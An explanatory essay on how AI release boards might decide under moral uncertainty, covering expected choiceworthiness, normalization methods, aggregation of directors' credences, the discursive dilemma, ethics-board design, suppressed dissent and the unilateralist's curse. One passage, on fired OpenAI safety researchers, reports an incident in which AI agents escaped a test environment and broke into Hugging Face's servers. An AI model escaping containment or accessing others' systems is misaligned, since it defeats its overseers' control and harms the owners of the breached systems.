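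Makins describes a lottery winner choosing between a donation to a malaria charity and a gift to relatives. The winner has 40% credence in a theory on which the donation scores 1,000 and the gift 10, and 60% credence in a theory on which the donation scores 40 and the gift 60. Under MEC, the donation is the better choice, with an expected score of 424 against 40 for the gift. But the winner might desire the donation only at a strength of 30, even if the first theory were true. If that figure replaced the 1,000 and the other numbers stayed the same, the gift would be the better choice, by 40 to 36.

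That flexibility prevents extreme theories from dominating, but it also lets self-interest affect the calculation. Makins accepts this because he is asking how people can best satisfy their own preferences, and he adds that a person who follows the method may still deserve moral criticism. This makes the method less useful to a release board. A developer that cared little about future generations could assign small numbers to the long-term view and truthfully report that it had followed the method, but the people at risk would have no reason to accept the result.

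### Range and variance normalization

Normalization adjusts each theory's scores by a fixed formula instead of looking for the true exchange rate. Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization, which treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. In the release case, every view's scores already run from 0 to 100, so the totals stay at 40, 70.5 and 60.

The rule favors theories that put most options at one extreme or the other. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible result is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and treats all wrong acts as about equally bad. If the rule equalizes the ranges over all possible options, a lie is as bad on the second theory as those 10 billion lives of agony are on the first. The person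 must then refuse to lie to a murderer, even to save their family, and even if their credence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

Variance normalization makes the spread of the scores equal instead. Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. To apply the method, one subtracts each theory's mean from its scores and divides by its standard deviation. On the present-welfare view, the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is about 43.2, so full release gets (100 − 60)/43.2, or 0.93. The complete results are:

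| | Full release | Staged release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-welfare | 0.93 | 0.46 | −1.39 |
| Risk-rights | −1.30 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| Long-term | −1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Total weighted by credence | −0.42 | +0.32 | +0.10 |

Staged release wins again. The three views have similar standard deviations, so the adjustment changes little.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend equal variance as the way to give theories equal say, meaning that only a theory's credence should determine its influence. A theory that scored every option the same would not influence any decision, so they measure a theory's say by its distance from complete indifference. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores. With two options, for example, a theory that scores them −4 and 1 is five times as far from indifference as one that scores them 3 and 4. Theories therefore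 have equal say when their standard deviations, and so their variances, are equal.

Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how credence will be divided among the theories, and then slightly increase the credence in one of them. The decision should improve a little by that theory's standards. If the theories have equal influence, the expected improvement is the same whichever theory gained credence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that only equal variance gives this result when the same normalized scores are used to make the decision and to measure the improvement.

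These arguments are good if the theories cannot be compared, and MacAskill and colleagues recommend the method only in that case. But giving the theories equal say is a mistake if the stakes are higher on one of them. If the board multiplied all the long-term scores by 1,000, their standard deviation would also rise by a factor of 1,000, and every number in the table would stay the same. A board that believed extinction was a thousand times worse than the raw scores implied could not express that belief.

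The same flaw appears when two theories obviously share a value. Suppose one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another counts animals too. A world with 100 humans and no animals scores 100 on both. Adding 800 animals leaves the score at 100 on the first theory and raises it to 500 on the second. Range normalization shrinks the second theory's scale to match the first, so the 100 humans are worth only 20 points on the second theory instead of 100. Someone who came to value animals would have to conclude that humans mattered less on the new theory than on the old one.

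### How the list of options changes the result

Normalization also depends on which options the board lists. Suppose a manager adds the option of withholding the new system and also shutting down older ones that hospitals already use. This option scores −100 on the present-welfare view and 90 on each of the others, which is lower on every view than withholding the new system alone. But adding it raises the standard deviation on the present-welfare view from about 43 to 79 and slightly lowers the standard deviations on the other two. Withholding now gets 0.46 and staged release 0.31, so an option that nobody would choose has reversed the board's decision. The decision also reverses under range normalization, where withholding scores 80 out of 100 and staged release 74.5.

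The remedies proposed for the Borda rule are no more reliable here. Giving each option a size doesn't help, because the shutdown is a new option rather than a version of an existing one. Removing any option that every view ranks below the same alternative would fail if the manager changed the shutdown so that one view ranked it slightly above withholding.

As with the Borda rule, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalize over only the available options rather than all conceivable ones. The implied exchange rate between theories then changes from one decision to the next. They accept this because they intend the method for cases where no true rate exists.

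*Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht, 2023) gives each theory the same total number of points, *s*, to be divided among the options. An option's new score is its old score multiplied by *s* and divided by the sum of that theory's old scores. No score may be negative. In the release case, with *s* at 100, full release gets 22.2, staged release 41.2 and withholding 36.6.

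Leicht argues that this method reflects stakes better because a theory's range can still vary. He compares a world of a trillion people with a welfare of 100 each to a world of a hundred people with a welfare of 101 each. Total utilitarianism gives nearly all its points to the larger world, while average utilitarianism gives 50.25 to the smaller world and 49.75 to the larger. The larger world therefore wins unless credence in average utilitarianism is above about 99.5%. Leicht concedes that the method limits the influence of theories with very high stakes, but he considers this a sensible compromise. Multiplying all the long-term scores by 1,000 would again leave the result unchanged.

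The fixed-sum method also depends on where a theory's zero point is set. If the board added 100 to every present-welfare score, that view's ranking of all options and gambles would stay the same, but withholding would beat staged release by 44.9 to 38.4. Leicht assumes that most cardinal theories provide some information about their zero points and treats the remaining freedom in setting them as a way to express stakes, but here that freedom lets whoever prepares the table choose the winner.

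### Averaging over uncertain exchange rates

A board that doesn't know the exchange rate may be tempted to average the possible rates. Suppose it thinks one long-term point is equally likely to be worth 5 present-welfare points or 0.2. The average is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.6 present-welfare points.

The board could also ask how many long-term points one present-welfare point is worth. The possible answers are again one fifth and 5, which average 2.6. Each view's points therefore seem to be worth 2.6 times as much as the other's. This contradiction arises because the first calculation holds the present-welfare unit fixed and lets the long-term unit vary, while the second does the reverse.

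In the release case, the decision depends on which unit the board holds fixed. Suppose the risk-rights view still shares a scale with the present-welfare view. If the board holds their shared unit fixed, *k* is 2.6, and withholding wins by 100 to 98.5. If it holds the long-term unit fixed, *k* is 1/2.6, about 0.38, and staged release wins easily.

Average and total utilitarianism raise a similar problem. MacAskill and colleagues note that the total view dominates nearly every real decision about population if the two theories agree about the stakes in a world with one person, while the average view dominates if they agree about the stakes in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

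A universal scale would, in principle, remove the contradiction, because each possibility would give both units a definite size. The board would then have to say whether it was unsure how much future generations matter, how much present welfare matters, or both. Without that information, an average exchange rate between the units is not neutral. The board should calculate the decision at each possible rate before averaging.

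### Reporting the rate at which the decision changes

An organization can often act without settling how theories compare. It can work out how far each view's scale could change before another option won, holding the other two fixed:

| View whose scale changes | Staged release wins if one of its points is worth |
|---|---|
| Present-welfare | Between about 0.67 and 4.8 points on the other views |
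| Risk-rights | Less than 1.75 points on the other views |
| Long-term | Less than 2.4 points on the other views |

Withholding ranks first outside these limits, except that full release ranks first if the present-welfare scale rises above 4.8. A board that cannot agree on an exact rate may still agree that the true one falls within the limits. These figures also depend on the credences, because under MEC doubling a view's scale has the same effect as doubling its credence relative to the others. The board should therefore report both the scales and the credences.

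The board can then look for a credible comparison that crosses a limit. Range, variance and fixed-sum normalization all keep the three scales close to equal when the table lists only the original options. The board should take little reassurance from this, since these methods would keep the scales close even if the stakes were very different. The comparison based on shared content is more informative. It put the long-term rate at about 9, so a board that finds it credible cannot call its choice of staged release robust.

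Such a board could try to improve the staged release before rejecting it. The revised version from the bargaining example, with tighter access, a short delay and a larger safety budget, scores 70, 75 and 80 on the three views. These changes raise the highest rate for the long-term view at which staged release still wins from 2.4 to 3.85, which is still below 9. If the scores on the other two views stayed at their original 80 and 60, staged release would need more than 92 points on the long-term view to win at a rate of 9. The engineers would then have a definite target, and the board would have a reason to withhold the system until they reached it.

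If the rate were 1,000, staged release would have to come within about 0.07 of a point of withholding on the long-term view, which no realistic safeguard is likely to achieve. The board would then have to decide whether it believed that comparison. If it released the system in stages anyway, it could publish the limit of 2.4 and its reasons for thinking the true rate was lower, so that critics could challenge the assumption behind the decision.

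## Whose moral uncertainty an organization should act on

The limit of 2.4 on the long-term scale depends on credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which the release case simply assigns to the organization. An organization has no beliefs apart from those of its directors, staff and owners, who usually disagree. Philosophers designed the rules for moral uncertainty to guide one person with one set of credences. A board that wants to use these rules must first decide whose credences to count and how to combine them.

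Barry and Tomlin, in *Moral Uncertainty and the Criminal Law*, discuss the same problem for legislatures. They point out that "we are uncertain" can mean that every member is unsure, or that the group has no consensus even though some members are certain. In the release case, every director might have a credence of 0.40 in the present-welfare view, or 40% of the directors might be certain of it while the rest are certain it is false. The averages are the same, but if all the directors are certain of their views, none ranks staged release first.

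The choice of group can also determine the decision. Suppose the average credence in the present-welfare view is 0.25 among the staff, 0.45 among the directors and 0.80 among the owners, and each group divides the rest between the other two views in the usual proportions. Under MEC, the organization should then withhold the system if it uses the staff's credences, stage the release if it uses the directors' and release the system fully if it uses the owners'. The directors may have the legal authority to decide, but that doesn't make their moral views more reliable than the staff's. Members of the public also have a claim to a say, and they may belong to none of these groups.

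### Averaging credences and voting on options

Suppose the board has three directors. Two have a credence of 0.20 in the present-welfare view and the third has 0.80. Each divides the remainder between the risk-rights and long-term views in the ratio 35 to 25, so the average credences are exactly those in the release case. Under MEC, the options score as follows:

| | Credence in present-welfare view | Full release | Staged release | Withhold |
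|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors 1 and 2 | 0.20 | 20 | 67.3 | 80 |
| Director 3 | 0.80 | 80 | 76.8 | 20 |
| Average | 0.40 | 40 | 70.5 | 60 |

If each director votes for the option with the highest score, withholding wins by two to one. If they average their credences first, they choose staged release. Directors 1 and 2 each score staged release about 13 points lower than withholding, while director 3 scores it about 57 points higher. Unlike a vote, averaging takes account of the size of these differences.

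Voting can also approve something that the group's members, on average, think is probably wrong. In Barry and Tomlin's example, 51% of legislators have a 51% credence that criminalizing some conduct is permissible, and the other 49% have zero credence. The bill passes, although the average credence is 26%. A board of seven could similarly approve a release if four directors were 55% confident that it was permissible and the other three were certain it was a grave wrong.

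Averaging gives directors an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose three directors have credences of 0.25, 0.32 and 0.38 in the present-welfare view. The average is about 0.317, just high enough for a staged release. The most cautious director prefers to withhold the system and can get that result by reporting 0.20, which lowers the average to 0.30. Using the middle credence would prevent this, because it stays at 0.32 however low a figure the cautious director reports. But this method also disregards how far the other directors' honest credences are from the middle one. For the directors in the table, the middle credence is 0.20, so the board would withhold the system, as it would after a vote.

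### Combining values, uncertainty and judgments

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish three operations that are easy to confuse:

- Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option into an overall evaluation. Someone did this to give staged release a score of 60 on the risk-rights view, weighing the vetted users' consent against the bystanders' lack of it.
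- Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible facts and moral views, weighted by their probabilities. MEC does this when it gives staged release a total of 70.5.
- Social aggregation combines the judgments or preferences of different people, as a board does when it votes.

Baum and Slavkovik focus mainly on AI systems that designers align with people's combined preferences, partly to avoid choosing a moral theory. They argue that social aggregation cannot replace the other two operations and only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. Someone still has to decide whose judgments count, how to collect and weigh them, and which procedure to use.

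Their example is an automated moderator that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Removing it protects a child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and respects the photograph's place in the public domain, but fails to protect the child's dignity. If the moderator counts the points in favor of each option, leaving it up wins by two to one. If any point against an option is enough to rule it out, neither option is permissible. Asking users to vote wouldn't solve this problem, because each user would have to weigh dignity against history before voting.

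Two directors may likewise vote for a staged release for different reasons, one because a firm moral view favors it and the other as a hedge between views, and the vote doesn't show this difference. Baum and Slavkovik want the assumptions behind a procedure to be explicit and open to challenge, though they don't conclude that groups should stop voting. They also draw on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that some matters are for particular individuals to decide, not the group. A director who holds the risk-rights view may think that a bystander's exposure to grave danger is such a matter, and so deny that any board vote could settle it.

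### Three responses to moral disagreement

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks what kind of problem moral disagreement is. If two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If one wants to ski and the other wants to snorkel, there is no fact to discover, and they need a fair compromise. Moral disagreement could call for either approach, or for a third:

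- A moral solution applies a moral theory or shared principles, largely ignoring who believes what. A charter that commits a company to present welfare is one example.
- A compromise solution treats people's views as claims to reconcile fairly, for instance by voting.
- An epistemic solution treats people's views as evidence about what is right. A board could use them to set its credences and then apply MEC.

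How much each director's opinion should count depends on whether the organization wants a compromise between the directors or is using their opinions as evidence about what is right. To reach a compromise, it might give each director an equal vote. If it treats their opinions as evidence, it should give less weight to a director who has never considered the arguments, and it should not count three directors who all relied on the same adviser as three independent sources.

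Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest. Choosing one theory is risky when people disagree about which theory is true, and the principles they agree on don't settle the questions they disagree about. She finds neither compromise nor epistemic solutions better in general, since either might produce decisions that people accept and that avoid extremes. People can also disagree about which method to use, and then about how to settle that disagreement, so the designer has to choose a starting point without complete agreement or certainty.

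She proposes choosing the starting point that minimizes moral risk, which combines the chance of a moral mistake with what would be lost. The choice depends heavily on the quality of the information. Inferring people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases and then combining them could be much riskier than looking for a coherent position in the work of moral philosophers. With better information about people's views, starting from those views could be less risky.

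This advice is useful when one method clearly has worse information. For example, a board shouldn't set its credences by polling employees whose shares will rise if it approves the release. The advice helps less when the methods risk different kinds of moral error. The board can't say whether wrongly exposing bystanders to risk is worse than wrongly withholding treatment without the comparison between theories that it was unable to settle.

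### The discursive dilemma

A board can also disagree about its reasons. Suppose it should release a system only if the benefits exceed the harms and the developer may impose the risk on others. Its three members judge as follows:

| | Do benefits exceed harms? | May the risk be imposed? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
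| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's judgments are consistent, but when the members vote on each question, a majority accepts each condition for release and a majority rejects the release. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. It first attracted attention in law, where three judges can find by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but also that the defendant is not liable.

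In an even sharper case of this conflict, List and Pettit imagine three workers who own a company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each worker will support this only if they believe that the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so a majority accepts each claim but nobody wants to give up the pay rise.

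List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. A procedure cannot guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of individual judgments, treats all members alike and treats all questions alike. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these properties, and it usually gives up treating all questions alike by letting its answers to some questions determine its answers to others.

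The board would release the system if it voted on the two conditions and derived the decision from them, but would withhold it if it voted only on the release. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List connects this choice to whether a group owes people collective reasons. On one account, agreement on what to do is enough, as when legislators unanimously protect a natural habitat without agreeing on whether its beauty, biodiversity or religious significance justifies doing so. On the opposite account, a legitimate decision needs reasons that the group itself has adopted and that fit its other decisions.

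The second account appeals to a developer that must explain itself to patients and bystanders. If the board voted only on the release, it could not give patients a collective reason for withholding the system, because a majority rejects each possible reason. But if it voted on the conditions, it would expose bystanders to a danger even though most members oppose the release, either because they think the board should not impose the danger or because they think the benefit is too small. When nobody can undo the release, requiring a majority for each condition and for the release itself is a sensible safeguard. The board could then publish the whole table so that patients could see where the members disagreed. This rule favors withholding, so the board should adopt it only if it thinks wrongly releasing a system is usually worse than wrongly withholding one.

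### Profit, exaggeration and the agenda

Voting on conditions gives members a reason to misstate their views. Member 2 thinks the benefits exceed the harms but opposes the release. By voting "no" on the benefits, member 2 can defeat that condition two to one and stop the release. The board would then record that the benefits were too small, although only member 3 believes that.

The chair has even more influence. After hearing the discussion, the chair can predict the result of voting on the conditions and the result of voting on the release, then choose which vote to hold. Spreading the questions over several meetings has a similar effect. If the board approves the estimate of benefits in January and the principle for imposing risk in March, a manager can argue in May that it has already committed itself to release. A chair who also writes the list of options can influence the result under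 the Borda rule by adding or removing options. The board should therefore fix the voting procedure before discussion begins, and let members other than the chair add questions to the agenda.

Profit can change people's views without deliberate manipulation. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn that commercial pressure may lead companies to neglect safety, and that investors who care more about profit can gradually change a company's priorities. They mention that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

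Gradual change is hard to notice. Suppose a board's average credence in the present-welfare view rises by 0.05 with each new product, from 0.40 to 0.80 after eight products. The first seven increases don't change the decision, and the eighth changes it from staged to full release. Averaging doesn't prevent this, because it cancels errors only when they point in different directions, and everyone on the board may be under the same commercial pressure. Members whose income doesn't depend on the release would be a better check. The board could also compare its present credences with those from several years earlier and ask what arguments explain the difference.

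### AI ethics boards

Schuett and colleagues set out the choices a company faces when it creates an ethics board. They suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should often choose the first members, and that the board will be more independent if it chooses their successors. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Disagreement about a decision should never be grounds for removal. The company should fund the board indirectly, for example through a trust that it funds years in advance.

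A board's voting rules can matter as much as its membership. If a ten-member board needs a majority of all its members, six must agree, but if it needs only a majority of those present and seven attend, four are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a large majority could bias a board toward inaction. Inaction would block a release if the company needs seven votes in favor, but would allow it if the company can launch the system unless seven members object.

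A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, and the board may have the power to veto or delay a release. The company might still ignore the decision and pay damages for breach of contract. An internal board usually has better access to information, but management can disband it, and its members are more exposed to retaliation. An external board depends more on what the company tells it, and the company may omit facts or bury them in long documents.

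The record of such boards is mixed. Google closed its eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it, following protests about some of its appointees. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an eleven-member ethics board for three years. In 2022, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine members resigned. Meta's Oversight Board has had more power. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions, but its decisions concerned content on Facebook and Instagram, not the release of AI systems.

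Axon's board shows why the right to be consulted is as important as the right to vote. The company announced its plan for schools without first asking the members, so their voting rules gave them no say in that decision. A release board needs the power to call its own meetings and a rule that nothing launches until the board has received the evidence.

### Whether dissent reaches the decision

The people who know most about a system's dangers often rank below those who make the company's decisions. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking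 out, but gave no details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

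The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists the recipients as the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The concerns therefore reached the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations on releases, but only after the researchers had lost their jobs.

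The public evidence does not establish which account is right. A company has good reason to have a rule protecting sensitive information, and it can enforce that rule while welcoming dissent. But even a justified dismissal can silence colleagues if they don't know exactly what the rule forbids. Suppose a board asks ten employees for their credence in the present-welfare view. Seven would answer 0.80 and three would answer 0.20, for an average of 0.62, which supports a staged release. If the three are afraid to answer, the average becomes 0.80, which supports a full release, and a board that sees only the average won't know that anyone stayed silent.

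Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. Employees could bring it sensitive evidence without going to the press, and the board could take that evidence to the directors. This depends on employees trusting the board, and Schuett and colleagues caution that a badly run channel could make things worse. A company could also write down in advance what its staff may tell an outside evaluator, and include any written objections with the evidence its directors receive before a release.

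### Several developers facing the same choice

Even if one developer hears every objection, another may release a similar system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study cases in which any member of a group can act alone and affect everyone. If *N* developers each have an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a release acceptable, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is

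1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%.

This can happen even if every developer is trying to serve the common good and is as likely to be too cautious as too bold. The most optimistic judgment determines whether the system is released, and that judgment tends to be more optimistic when there are more developers. The 41% figure depends on the developers' errors being independent. If all five relied on the same faulty evaluation, the figure would stay at 10%.

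Moral disagreement can have the same effect. Suppose five developers agree on the facts but have credences of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 in the present-welfare view. The average is 0.44, which supports a staged release. The developer with a credence of 0.8 will still choose a full release, and everyone will face the danger.

The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. If a release needs the approval of five bodies and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, a good release has a 41% chance of being blocked. Adding vetoes therefore makes harmful releases less likely but also blocks more beneficial ones.

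Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways of following it:

- Developers can share their evidence and reasoning. This may resolve the disagreement, but some evidence is dangerous to share, and people may still disagree after seeing it.
- Each developer can allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. In one version of the model, a lone developer should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four should wait for an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero.
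- Developers can defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote while keeping their own opinions. If they can't hold a vote, each can act only if it thinks most of the others would approve.

Majority voting is very effective if the errors are independent, because at least three of the five developers would have to make the same mistake, which has a probability of about 0.9%. Collective restraint has a precedent in biology. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following year. It is less clear who should vote on an AI release. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because it leaves out people who thought using the ability would be wrong and so never developed it.

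The principle could also discourage whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues respond that the relevant group might include outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. Without that qualification, an AI company could use the principle to demand silence from an employee while releasing its own systems without asking anyone.

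Developers can reply that if one company holds back, another may take the lead. The model partly supports them, since even if one of the five developers promises never to release the system, the chance that one of the others wrongly does so is still about 34%. But if the system is equally harmful whoever releases it, releasing it first raises the chance of harm from about 34% to 100%. As with Anthropic's argument about careless rivals, the reply justifies a release only if the release would lower the total risk. Bostrom and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that an action's value does not depend on who takes it.

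Developers can meet part of the concern with a conditional agreement, in which each promises to accept a joint decision only if the others do too. Bostrom and colleagues consider excluding from the vote any party that intends to ignore a result it dislikes, because that party would influence the others without giving up any freedom. Exclusion wouldn't stop that party from acting, and a national regulator could stop it only within its own country. If each country decides separately, the most permissive one can still allow a release that endangers all the others.
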